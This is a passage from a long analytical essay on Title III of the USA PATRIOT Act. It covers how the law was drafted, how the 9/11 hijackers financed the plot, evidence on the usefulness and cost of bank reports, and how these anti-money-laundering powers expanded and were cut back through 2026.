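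Congress could also write a law quickly when it wanted to. It drafted the aviation security law after the attacks, and Bush signed it on 19 November, less than four weeks after the PATRIOT Act. According to York's account, the Senate made mistakes because it was hurrying to finish by the one-month anniversary of the attacks. It proposed putting the Justice Department in charge of airport security, but House researchers, who looked at the question more closely, concluded that this would be enormously burdensome for Justice and chose the Transportation Department. They also studied airports in Israel and Europe and decided that the best systems used private screeners under government supervision. The final law kept the choice of Transportation but not the private screeners, perhaps because a Gallup poll had found that 77% of the public wanted federal ones.

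The text of Title III suggests that without the existing drafts, Congress would have passed a shorter title with more deadlines for Treasury rules, and the banks would have fought over the substance at the Treasury. Sections 314 and 326, which were new, mostly tell the Treasury to write rules by a deadline, while section 313, which was in Levin's August bill, sets out a detailed test for a shell bank. Section 319, with its rules on who may contest a seizure and when, would have been hard to draft in three weeks. The contrast between old and new sections isn't perfect, because section 312 also predates the attacks and still leaves "beneficial owner" undefined.

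### Other bills that followed a shock

The attacks were not enough to pass every bill. An economic stimulus bill failed in the same months, although both parties said the economy needed help, and a smaller one became law only in March 2002. York writes that the two sides fought over tax cuts much as they had in the spring. They gave way on security, where resistance hurt them in the polls, but held firm on issues where it didn't. So it mattered that the banking rules reached Congress as a measure against terrorist money, because two years earlier Congress had treated them as a dispute about banks.

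The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts and auditors, involved several of the same people. Sarbanes chaired the Senate committee, Oxley chaired the House committee, and Gramm was the senior Republican on Sarbanes's committee. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and in April 2002 the House passed a fairly mild bill. Sarbanes got a stricter one through his committee in June over Gramm's opposition. A week later, the telephone company WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts by billions of dollars. The Senate then passed the stricter bill 97 to 0, and Gramm voted for the final version.

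Here too, some of the ideas had failed before. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to stop audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. It retreated after the firms and their allies in Congress objected. The 2002 Act banned many of those services.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thought this was exactly what was wrong with it. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she argued that advocates had handed old proposals to legislators who were in too much of a hurry to examine them. She went through the research on four of the Act's requirements:

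- audit committees made up only of independent directors
- the limits on consulting by auditors
- a ban on company loans to executives
- signed certification of the accounts by top executives

She found little evidence that they would improve audits or protect investors. In later work she argued that emergency financial laws should expire unless Congress renews them. Under section 303, Title III does not expire by default.

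Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that Romano had understated both how favourable the research was and how much Congress had deliberated. John Coates of Harvard pointed to the Act's new board for inspecting auditors. He thought its benefits would come slowly and be hard to measure, while companies had paid the costs at once.

In 2012, John Coffee of Columbia defended lawmaking after a crisis more generally. He argued that organised firms outlast scattered investors in quiet times, so a reform postponed until calm returns may never pass. The history of H.R. 3886 supports his argument. But a bad reform may need a crisis just as much as a good one. We can't infer much about whether a proposal would work from the fact that bankers or accountants opposed it, or that it was shelved for three years.

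In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, offered an amendment to extend background checks to sales at gun shows and through online advertisements. Polls found that around 90% of Americans supported wider checks. The Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour, but the amendment needed 60 votes and failed.

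This case is an imperfect test of how much a ready text helps. The two senators announced their compromise a week before the vote and almost four months after the shooting. But the idea was much older. The Senate had approved checks at gun shows in 1999, after the Columbine school shooting, and that measure never became law either.

The opponents' position seems a more important difference. After 11 September, the banks gave up open opposition and worked on the wording. After Sandy Hook, the National Rifle Association opposed the amendment openly, and many senators had more to fear from its voters than from the 90%. The amendment's supporters also lacked a measure, like the surveillance powers in 2001, that their opponents badly wanted and could get only by accepting background checks.

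| Measure | Shock | Drafted before the shock? | Could opponents safely block it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3886 | Bank of New York affair, 1999 | No, but within months | Yes | No floor vote |
| Title III | Attacks of 2001 | Most of the foreign-bank rules | No | Law in 45 days |
| Aviation security | Attacks of 2001 | Mostly not | No | Law in ten weeks |
| Economic stimulus | Attacks of 2001 | The main ideas | Yes | Failed that year |
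| Sarbanes-Oxley | Enron and WorldCom | Some of the ideas | Not after WorldCom | Law in July 2002 |
| Manchin-Toomey | Sandy Hook, 2012 | Only the idea | Yes | Six votes short |

### How far the comparison goes

The fourth column predicts every result in the table, but this is less impressive than it looks because the best evidence that opponents could safely block a bill is that they blocked it. That judgement is useful only if it is made before the vote, from evidence such as polls, the opponents' public statements and whether they need another part of the same bill.

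The table can still rule out some simple lessons. A shock and a worked-out proposal aren't enough together, because the gun amendment and the stimulus had both and didn't pass. A draft from before the shock isn't strictly necessary either, because the aviation law passed with little earlier text to draw on. For Title III, the earlier drafts made it possible to pass a long and technical law in six weeks.

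Title III alone can't show how often a crisis turns stalled proposals into law. People study it because it passed, and bills that failed even after a disaster leave much less to study. A fairer test would count how many of the security and banking bills pending on 10 September 2001 became law in the following year. Birkland's statement that Congress enacted "many" of the existing ideas about terrorism doesn't give a proportion.

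Title III does allow a small version of that test. The night before the vote, House leaders cut from H.R. 3004 a ban on card payments to Internet gambling sites. The ban had the same sponsors as the rest of the bill and came up after the same attacks. Its text was also ready, since Leach had a bill for it before the attacks. Congress did not pass a similar ban until 2006, as part of a port security bill.

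## Would the rules have caught the hijackers, and have they worked since?

Title III would almost certainly not have exposed the hijackers through their payments. A quick search for two of their names might have led the FBI to them, but Congress did not write the sections that support such a search until after the attacks. The record since 2001 is harder to judge because, although investigators clearly use the reports banks file, nobody has shown how much less money criminals and terrorists move because of them.

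### How the hijackers used American banks

The fullest account is *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (Roth, Greenburg and Wille, 2004), written by staff of the 9/11 Commission, the independent body that investigated the attacks. It estimates that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' accounts in the United States. The commissioners did not formally approve the monograph, but one of them, Gorton (2004), gave the Senate Banking Committee the same figures.

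About $130,000 came by wire. Most of that came from Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, a nephew of the plot's leader, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. He worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai and kept the plot's cash in a laundry bag at home. The monograph's appendix, the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, gives enough detail to follow his largest transfer:

1. In September 2000 Ali took local banknotes worth $70,000 to the UAE Exchange Centre in Dubai, which did not require identification.
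2. The exchange converted the money to dollars and sent it through its correspondent account at Citibank.
3. SunTrust Bank in Florida credited the joint account of Mohamed Atta and Marwan al-Shehhi, who were learning to fly.

Mohammed was displeased when he heard, because he thought such a large sum would alert the security services. Ali had not worried, since Dubai computer firms often sent amounts like that.

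The hijackers brought in most of the rest as cash and traveller's cheques, or used cards to draw on accounts abroad. They all opened their American accounts in their own names, with passports and other documents. The staff found no evidence for press reports that they gave false Social Security numbers. Bank employees had sometimes filled in the box for that number with the customer's date of birth or visa number.

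SunTrust came closest to suspecting something. In June 2001 a branch refused to cash a $2,180 cheque for al-Shehhi, because his documents showed different addresses and his signature didn't seem to match. The manager warned other branches to watch the account for fraud. The bank never considered telling the government, as it had no evidence that he had done anything illegal.

No bank filed a SAR on any of the 19 men before the attacks, and the staff concluded that none should have, even in hindsight. The first two hijackers to arrive did open an account in San Diego with $9,900, just below the level at which a bank must report cash. But one such deposit is weak evidence of structuring, and a SAR about it would have contained nothing about terrorism.

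### Three sections against the facts

The shell bank ban in section 313 would have changed nothing, because the money came through exchange houses that customers could walk into and through large banks such as Dresdner and Standard Chartered. Section 312, on correspondent accounts, might have led Citibank to press the UAE Exchange Centre to identify its customers, but that probably wouldn't have deterred Ali. He had sent his first transfer through a different exchange, which copied his work ID. The copy helped the FBI identify him after the attacks, but it didn't stop the payment.

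The hijackers would also have passed the identity checks in section 326, because they had real passports. Checking their names against a terrorist list when they opened their accounts would have found nothing, because the government didn't add the two it knew about to its watchlists until late August 2001. The 2003 rule would at least have produced better records, with a passport number in place of a repeated date of birth.

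Section 352 requires compliance programmes, which banks already had, so it mattered more for money transmitters such as Western Union. From 8 to 10 September the hijackers used Western Union to send $18,260 of unspent money to an accomplice in the United Arab Emirates, in four transfers. A good programme might have flagged the pattern, though nothing about it suggested an attack. Any report would probably have come too late, since a bank has 30 days to file a SAR and a similar deadline for Western Union would have fallen in October.

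The stricter "Know Your Customer" rule that regulators withdrew in 1999 might not have done better. SunTrust would have had to work out which transactions were normal for Atta and al-Shehhi, and $70,000 from Dubai might have stood out. But if the bank had asked, they could have truthfully said the money was for flight lessons and living expenses.

*Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, the chapter on banks in the 9/11 Commission's monograph, explains why this problem is general. A drug dealer has to deposit large sums, and his bank knows enough about his supposed business to see that they don't fit. A terrorist cell needs little money and spends it like anyone else. After the attacks, a consortium of the largest New York banks spent two years with government investigators trying to build a financial profile of terrorist operatives, and concluded that it couldn't be done.

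### A search by name

The government did have a lead on two of the hijackers. In late August 2001 it realised that Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it connected with al-Qaeda, were probably in the United States. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until 10 September. They paid for hotel rooms by debit card, and on 27 August al-Hazmi bought tickets for American Airlines Flight 77. Shared addresses and purchases linked the pair to the other three hijackers on that flight.

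The FBI could hardly have asked thousands of banks one by one. Under the regulation that followed section 314, it can send a name to all of them through FinCEN. The banks have two weeks to report a match, or sometimes two days in an emergency. If the FBI had sent such a request on 27 August, replies would have been due by 10 September, the day before the attacks, or by 29 August under the emergency deadline. Agents would then have needed a subpoena to see the transactions.

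The recently retired founder of the FBI's terrorist financing unit told the staff that under the new system the FBI would find al-Mihdhar "in a heartbeat", though he was judging his own work. The unit also relied on direct contacts at banks and fast subpoenas under older law, so Title III made such a search easier but may not have been essential to it. An agent gave a more concrete example, a terrorism case in which conventional methods found two accounts and a section 314 request found 19 more.

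A name search needs good identifying details. An official at one large financial institution counted 85 Mohamed Attas in New York City. Section 326 therefore has a purpose beyond stopping impostors, because institutions can use passport numbers to distinguish customers with the same name.

Sections 314 and 326, which were most relevant to the attacks, had no counterpart in the bills of 2000 and August 2001. The older provisions on foreign banks had almost nothing to do with how the hijackers paid for anything. Those provisions may still be good rules against corruption and drug money, but the attacks were not evidence that they were needed.

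### How many reports, and who reads them

FinCEN counted about 204,000 SARs from banks in 2001 and 649,000 in 2007. Firms of all kinds filed 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Some of the growth comes from industries that did not have to file them in 2001 and from software that flags unusual payments.

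Banks also have a reason to file when in doubt, since a missing report can bring a penalty and an unnecessary one costs only the time to write it. Regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for BSA violations each year from 2015 to 2018, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

Cash reports are far more numerous, at 21.5 million in fiscal year 2025. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the system, puts that year's total across all categories at about 28.7 million, or some 78,000 a day.

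The best figures on use are for these cash reports. Firms filed roughly 167 million of them between 2014 and 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that investigators opened about 5.4% of them, or some nine million, through FinCEN's portal. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. The dissenters' objection to H.R. 3886 was reasonable in 2000 and is stronger now.

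Yet nearly all the agencies in GAO's survey used cash reports and considered them important. Both findings can be true because an agent may badly need the one report that names a suspect, and neither the agent nor the bank knows in advance which report that will be.

No official figure shows what share of SARs investigators read. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of SARs. That probably understates how many are used, because an agent can read a SAR without contacting the bank.

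Investigators mostly speak well of the reports. GAO surveyed a sample of staff designed to represent six federal agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used BSA reports between 2015 and 2018, with a margin of error of three percentage points. They most often found the reports relevant for identifying new subjects or expanding an investigation. In FinCEN's survey for 2025, 91% of users found the data valuable, but only about 1,400 people completed it. FinCEN warns about the response rate, and GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) reports that only 2% to 10% of those asked answered FinCEN's earlier surveys.

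### Arrests, convictions and seizures

The FBI compares the people it is investigating with the reports in the database. FinCEN gives these results for fiscal year 2025:

| FBI programme | Subjects named in SARs | SARs naming them | Active investigations linked to SARs or cash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized crime and drugs | 1,353 | 2,173 | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 5,257 | 14,167 | 38.8% |
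| Transnational crime by designated terrorist groups | 581 | 1,166 | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 848 | 1,990 | 27.4% |
| International terrorism | 279 | 636 | 15.1% |

The SARs in the table add up to about 20,000, or 0.4% of those filed that year. The true share of useful reports must be higher, since hundreds of other agencies can search the same database.

International terrorism has the lowest share of linked investigations, as the commission's staff would have predicted. Other parts of Title III show the same pattern. Of 1,065 requests under section 314 in 2025, 58 concerned terrorism. Firms cited information from another firm in more than 65,000 SARs, about 80 of which were related to terrorism. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) reported 42 terrorism-related SARs of this kind, and its *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) reported 62. These low numbers may simply mean that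 there are few terrorists to find, but in practice Title III is mainly a law against fraud, drugs and other crime for profit.

The FBI also arrested 5,957 people "tied to" BSA reports in 2025, and courts convicted 2,795. These figures don't show whether a report started a case, contributed to it or was only on file.

The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators publish more. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025, the database held at least one report on the main subject. But with over 20 million cash reports a year, the database must also include many honest shopkeepers. The figure would be more informative alongside the share for similar taxpayers not under investigation.

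A better indication is that 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. Cash reports started 9.2% of those, or about 1% of all the investigations, and SARs started about 10%. Cato misread the figures, attributing the whole 11.7% to SARs and a separate 9.2% to cash reports. The correct figures strengthen its case against cash reports.

In fiscal years 2023 to 2025, the tax investigators' cases that had a report on the main subject led to seizures averaging $799 million, apparently per year. The government permanently kept about $454 million of that. GAO found no complete government-wide data on the results of such investigations. Justice Department records show that 1,204 defendants charged with money laundering had a guilty outcome in 2018 and 971 did in 2022, although the pandemic slowed the courts in between.

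### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost vary widely, largely because they measure different things:

- GAO added up the direct costs of 11 banks in 2018, which ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. They came to about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The sample was too small and too varied to represent the industry.
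- The Bank Policy Institute's 19 large banks said they spent about $2.4 billion in 2017. That included compliance with economic sanctions, which is a separate body of law.
- LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, surveyed compliance managers in 2018 and scaled up their answers to about $25 billion a year for American financial firms.

The first estimate is the most careful, and it supports small-town bankers' 1999 prediction that the rules would cost them proportionally more. On average, checking identities accounted for 29% of the 11 banks' costs and filing reports for 28%. None of the estimates subtracts what a bank would spend anyway to protect itself from fraud or includes the costs to customers who lose their accounts.

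### The critics

Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, made the harshest assessment in 2020. He compared the criminal money that authorities recover worldwide with estimates of how much criminals make. By his calculation, anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and complying with it costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

Pol's total for criminal income is a rough guess, as all such totals are, but even if it were off by a factor of ten, authorities would be taking less than 1%. A better objection is that recovering money is only one aim of the rules. A SAR that helps convict a trafficker can do a lot of good without recovering any money. Pol's figure is therefore strong evidence that the rules do not take the profit out of crime, but weaker evidence that they are useless.

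Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a law professor at Stanford, argued in 2003 that American laundering prosecutions had only a tenuous connection with disrupting criminal finance. Prosecutors mostly used the laundering laws to add to the punishment of people they had already caught for drug dealing or another common crime. If so, we might learn little about hidden financial networks from a rising number of convictions. The tax investigators' figures partly fit his view, since almost nine in ten of their cases began without a report. But one case in ten is not trivial, and agents in GAO's survey said they often found new suspects through reports.

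Critics also object to de-risking, in which banks close or refuse the accounts of a whole class of customers instead of judging each one. Suppose a bank earns $3,000 a year from a small firm that sends migrants' wages home, and expects to spend $10,000 checking the firm's payments. The bank will probably close the account even if it believes the firm is honest. GAO found that banks in its sample limited higher-risk activities to manage costs.

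In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of firms that carried most of the money Somalis in the United States sent to their families. Banks in small countries and charities that work in war zones have had similar trouble. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018.

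Sanctions and low profits, as well as Title III, lead banks to drop such customers. In 2023 the Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor in these decisions, but the cost of complying with the rules is part of what makes the accounts unprofitable. De-risking can also defeat the rules' purpose if the money then moves as cash outside the banks, because banks can't report transactions they don't handle.

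The commission's staff also warned in 2004 that, without a reliable profile of terrorists, banks might judge customers by religion, ethnicity or country of origin, which would be unfair and would find few terrorists.

### The defenders

The best evidence that defenders of the rules have is what investigators can do once they have a name. The hijackers left a paper trail linking them to each other and to Ali, which the FBI followed after the attacks. According to the 9/11 Commission staff, the FBI's faster system later helped it find terrorist operatives abroad and prevent several attacks. The public account doesn't identify those attacks, so outsiders can't check the claim.

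Another argument for the rules is that they deter criminals. The staff thought most launderers knew it was dangerous to push large amounts of cash through an American bank, so many smuggled it over the border or split it between dozens of accounts, which was slower and more expensive. They judged the deterrent effect on terrorists "significant" but added that nobody could measure it meaningfully. Pushing criminals onto other routes helps only if those routes are more expensive or riskier for them.

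Title III also gives the Treasury influence over foreign banks that no American regulator supervises, because those banks need correspondent accounts at US banks to pay in dollars. In October 2025, FinCEN used section 311 to cut the Cambodian firm Huione Group off from the American financial system. The shell bank ban may have worked better than anything else in Title III, since it closed the route that Hanover Bank had used through Harris. But this is hard to confirm, because there is no record of the accounts that US banks would have opened without the ban.

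### Why the effect is hard to measure

Measuring what share of dirty money the rules stop requires knowing how much there is. The estimate at the start of Title III implied roughly $600 billion to $1.5 trillion a year at the time. If authorities had recovered $1 billion in a year, their success rate would have been 0.17% using the low figure and 0.07% using the high one.

Deterred crime is even harder to count, because it leaves no record. A fall in SARs about a certain kind of fraud could mean that fraudsters gave up or learned to avoid notice. Researchers also lack a good comparison group. Title III applied to the whole country, so they can't compare banks under the new rules with similar American banks that were exempt.

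The government caused other gaps itself. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981) found that investigators did not use the reports widely and that the reports' potential value was unknown. In 2020, Congress told the Justice Department to inform FinCEN how it used the reports, but GAO still found the department falling short, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2025) again concluded that agencies could better assess their progress.

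The effect of raising the reporting thresholds is easier to estimate. FinCEN estimated that doubling them would have cut cash reports by 65% and SARs by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they feared losing useful intelligence. FinCEN already records which reports investigators open in its portal, so it can check how many of those reports fall below any threshold Congress considers.

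## How did the powers grow after 2001, and where have they been cut back?

For more than twenty years after the attacks, the government kept extending Title III's rules to new businesses and new kinds of money. It made its first large cuts in 2025, mostly to the newest rules.

The best-known theory of crisis powers, Robert Higgs's "ratchet effect", predicts a somewhat different pattern. In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, Higgs, an economic historian, argued that the US federal government grew in the 20th century mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression. He argued that after each crisis it gave up many of its new powers but never returned to its old level. According to an essay on the economics website Econlib, the same effect occurred in government surveillance after 11 September. The site's entry on the growth of government says that the powers survive because they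 end up in statutes, agency decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

Some economists object that governments also grew without such crises. Tyler Cowen cited Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still built a large state. Bryan Caplan replied in the comments at Econlib (2014) that, according to the data, Sweden went through these crises without fighting in them, and that after 1945 its government gave up only some of its growth. Higgs himself answers, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that his critics wrongly took him to mean only government spending.

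Title III's reach can be measured by how many businesses have to identify and report on people, and how much they have to find out. Government spending would be a poor measure, because banks and their customers bear most of the cost. If there was a ratchet, these requirements would have jumped in 2001, been partly cut back once the fear had faded, and remained above their level of 10 September 2001.

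### The review that Congress cancelled

Congress had its first scheduled chance to cut back the powers on 1 October 2004, when it could start using the review clause in section 303 to end Title III by resolution. No such resolution came to a vote. In December 2004, eleven weeks after the review clause became usable, Congress deleted section 303 through a one-sentence provision in the intelligence reform law that followed the 9/11 Commission's report.

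The surveillance powers in the same Act met more resistance. Sixteen sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. Senators from both parties blocked their renewal with a filibuster that December, and Congress passed two short extensions. In March 2006 it made 14 of the sections permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. One of those two was section 215, on business records, which the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden exposed this in 2013, Congress renewed the section in 2015 only with a ban on bulk collection. The section expired in March 2020 when the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal.

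The expiry dates explain much of the difference. Supporters of section 215 had to win a majority every few years to keep it, while Title III stayed in force unless Congress acted. But the dates don't explain all of it, since Congress made most of the surveillance sections permanent when it had to vote on them. The law of March 2006 even raised some penalties for terrorist financing.

Financial reports also provoke less anger than wiretaps. Banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a SAR, so few customers know they have been reported. Even a large leak did not turn the public against the system. In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs. The scandal was that banks had kept moving money they had themselves reported as suspicious. This strengthened the case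 for stricter banking rules rather than for cutting surveillance, as Snowden's leak had done.

Bankers were the most likely opponents, and by 2005 they were complaining about the volume of reports. They asked to be excused from particular duties, such as filing cash reports on long-standing business customers, but did not campaign to repeal Title III.

### One industry after another

The Treasury could extend Title III without going back to Congress, mainly by deciding which industries to exempt from the compliance programmes in section 352. In April 2002 it issued rules for a few industries and temporarily exempted most others, then lifted the exemption for some of them. The table shows the year regulators issued each rule.

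| Business | Compliance programme | SARs |
|---|---|---|
| Money transmitters | 2002 | 2000 |
| Stockbrokers | 2002 | 2002 |
| Casinos | 1990s | 2002 |
| Mutual funds | 2002 | 2006 |
| Dealers in precious metals and jewels | 2005 | No duty |
| Life insurers | 2005 | 2005 |
| Mortgage lenders other than banks | 2012 | 2012 |
| Government-sponsored housing lenders | 2014 | 2014 |

Not all of this growth resulted from the attacks. Casinos already had anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Treasury had decided in 2000 to require money transmitters to file suspicious activity reports (SARs). The Treasury has also left some of its power unused. Travel agencies, pawnbrokers and car dealers have had a "temporary" exemption from the programme requirement for more than twenty years, and Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) does not include them in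 its list of industries that must have programmes.

In March 2013 FinCEN extended the rules to virtual currency by issuing guidance, without writing a new regulation. It interpreted the existing definition of a money transmitter, which covers anyone who accepts money, "or other value that substitutes for currency", from one person and passes it on to another. Under that interpretation, a firm that takes a customer's $500 and sends bitcoin to someone else is a money transmitter, so it has to register, run a compliance programme and file SARs. A person who buys bitcoin to spend it is only a user and has no such duties.

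Bitcoin did not exist in 2001, but section 359 widened the statutory definition to include informal networks that move value without using banks, and a cryptocurrency exchange fits that description fairly well. The guidance made exchanges' status clear, but it also brought a new industry under the BSA without a vote in Congress or public comment.

### Strip clubs and a runaway lawyer

Investigators soon used Title III in cases unrelated to terrorism. In 2003, FBI agents in Las Vegas used section 314 to look for accounts belonging to a strip club owner and to local politicians suspected of taking bribes from him. Members of Congress from Nevada protested that they had voted for a law against terrorists.

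The agents acted legally, because section 314 covers money laundering as well as terrorism. But a member of Congress who had followed the floor debate in October 2001 might reasonably have expected the section to be used against terrorism.

The Justice Department publicized another case. An Illinois lawyer had cheated his clients out of millions of dollars and fled to Belize, where he put some of the money in local banks. The department could not recover it through the courts there. Levin had written section 319 for this kind of problem, and the department used it to take about $1.7 million from a Belizean bank's correspondent account in the United States.

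### New targets for section 311

The first cases under the special measures also had little to do with al-Qaeda. In December 2002 the Treasury made its first findings of "primary money laundering concern", against Ukraine and Nauru, the Pacific island whose banks had handled large sums of Russian money. Since then it has made more than twenty, mostly against individual foreign banks.

Banco Delta Asia, a small family-controlled bank in Macau, showed how strong the power was. In September 2005 the Treasury accused it of helping North Korea launder money from counterfeiting and smuggling, and proposed to bar it from holding correspondent accounts in the United States. Within days customers withdrew about a third of its deposits. The Macau authorities took over the bank and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. Other banks in the region cut ties with North Korea. All this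 happened before the Treasury issued its final rule in March 2007.

By then the United States wanted the money released, because North Korea had made its return a condition for nuclear talks. Commercial banks still refused to handle it, so in June 2007 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to transfer the $25 million to a bank in Russia. FinCEN repealed the rule against Banco Delta Asia in 2020.

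In 2001, Gramm secured a promise that the Treasury would close accounts only by regulation, with time for comments. That protection may come too late for a small bank, because its customers and correspondent banks leave before the rule is final. The Latvian bank ABLV collapsed within two weeks of a section 311 proposal in February 2018.

A bank that survives long enough can challenge the rule against it in court. FBME Bank, which had a Tanzanian licence but operated mainly in Cyprus, persuaded a federal judge to block its rule in August 2015. He thought FinCEN had probably disclosed too little of its unclassified evidence and had not properly considered milder measures. FinCEN reissued the rule with a fuller explanation, and the court upheld it in 2017. FBME had still received the kind of review Gramm had asked for.

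In October 2023, FinCEN proposed using section 311 against cryptocurrency mixing abroad, the first time the Treasury had used the section against a class of transactions. In mixing, 100 people might each put one bitcoin into a pool and later take one out at a new address. Anyone can see the payments on the public ledger, but nobody can easily tell who received whose coin. The proposal would have required financial firms to report such transactions, with the customer's wallet and IP addresses, but would not have banned them. It also covered anyone who used a wallet only once or delayed a payment to hide its timing, and it set no minimum amount. According to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026), the exchange Coinbase objected that firms would end up reporting ordinary transactions in bulk.

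FinCEN announced this plan 12 days after Hamas attacked Israel, and named Hamas among the groups that used mixers. Although FinCEN had a finished draft and a recent crisis, and didn't need a vote in Congress, the rule never took effect. FinCEN withdrew both the proposal and the finding on 5 October 2026. It said it still believed that criminals used mixers to hinder investigations, but cited commenters' concerns that the broad definition could have "a chilling effect on legitimate activity" and that firms would face a large reporting burden.

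The 2025 action against the Cambodian Huione Group was more conventional. FinCEN estimated that the group had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. It linked about $373 million of that to particular kinds of crime, mostly online scams but also $37 million from North Korean hacking. The final rule bars US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for Huione. The banks must also take reasonable steps to stop Huione's payments from reaching them through other foreign banks, the way Hanover Bank's payments reached Harris. The rule has less effect on cryptocurrency that moves between wallets without passing through a bank.

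Meanwhile, Congress gave the Treasury versions of section 311 that require fewer steps. A 2021 law on Russian money laundering and a 2024 law on fentanyl let it cut off a foreign firm by order, without a regulation, so Gramm's main concession no longer applies in those cases. In June 2025 the Treasury used the fentanyl law against two Mexican banks and a brokerage.

### The owners behind companies

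In May 2016 FinCEN issued a rule requiring banks, stockbrokers, mutual funds and futures firms to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. It had proposed the rule in 2014, and finished it a month after politicians around the world were embarrassed by the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that had set up thousands of offshore companies. Since May 2018, firms have had to identify every person who owns at least 25% of a company, and one person who runs it. If five partners own equal shares, the bank needs only the name of a manager, because each partner owns just 20%.

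The 2016 rule also requires these firms to understand the purpose of each customer relationship, build a risk profile and watch for transactions that don't fit it. These duties cover most of what regulators proposed in the 1998 "Know Your Customer" draft, which they dropped after a public outcry. The 2016 rule drew little public notice. Banks had by then been building such profiles for years, partly because their examiners expected it, so FinCEN could present the duty as existing practice.

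Banks learned who owned their customers, but the government still had no list of company owners. Levin had introduced a bill to fix this in 2008, and the House passed a later version in 2019. Like the 2001 rules, the proposal became law as part of a larger bill. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the Corporate Transparency Act was part of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which Congress put into the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed the defence bill for reasons unrelated to company ownership, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. From January 2024, companies had to report their owners to FinCEN unless they were exempt. The law passed without an attack preceding it, after its supporters had spent twelve years building a coalition.

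The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025, also expanded the powers without a crisis. It regulates stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. It treats issuers as financial institutions under the BSA. The industry accepted this because it wanted the legal recognition the rest of the Act offered.

It is less certain how much issuers will have to know about the people who use their coins. Suppose Ann buys 1,000 coins from the issuer and sends them to Ben, who sends them to Carla. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that regulators would require issuers to identify only their direct customers, in this case Ann. The regulators considered a wider duty unfeasible. The issuer would be in much the same position as Harris Bank, which knew Standard Bank but not Hanover, except that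 the issuer could see the coins move on a public ledger.

According to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026), the OCC issued its main rule for stablecoin issuers on 21 October 2026, and it takes effect on 18 January 2027. The rule covers reserves, capital and redemption. The anti-money-laundering and customer identification rules were still proposals in early November.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

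| Rule or proposal | What happened | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report their owners | Treasury exempted US companies in March 2025, permanently in August 2026 | Applies to some foreign companies; states are suing |
| Investment advisers run programmes and file SARs | Start moved from January 2026 to January 2028 | Treasury may narrow it first |
| Professionals report cash purchases of homes by companies and trusts | Took effect on 1 March 2026; a court struck it down on 19 March | No duty to report while the order stands |
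| Reports on crypto mixing and private wallets | FinCEN withdrew both proposals in October 2026 | Never took effect |
| Lower threshold for records of cross-border payments | FinCEN withdrew the 2020 proposal in November 2026 | Never took effect |

The exemption for companies was by far the biggest cut. Wiley Rein's *FinCEN Guts Corporate Transparency Act* (2025) uses FinCEN's own estimates to show that the number of companies covered fell from roughly 32 million to just under 12,000, a drop of more than 99.9%. Congress did not vote on this change. According to Thomson Reuters' *New rule provides broad exemptions from beneficial ownership reporting* (2025), the Treasury relied on its general power to grant exemptions and did not take comments first because it had set itself a deadline of 21 March. Critics of the BSA had long complained about the Treasury's wide discretion, which the Treasury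 used here to shrink a reporting requirement.

FinCEN presented the change as relief for small businesses. They had a fair complaint, since a family firm with nothing to hide had to file a report and keep it up to date or risk a penalty. But the exemption also covers the US shell companies that Congress was targeting, so their owners no longer have to tell FinCEN who they are.

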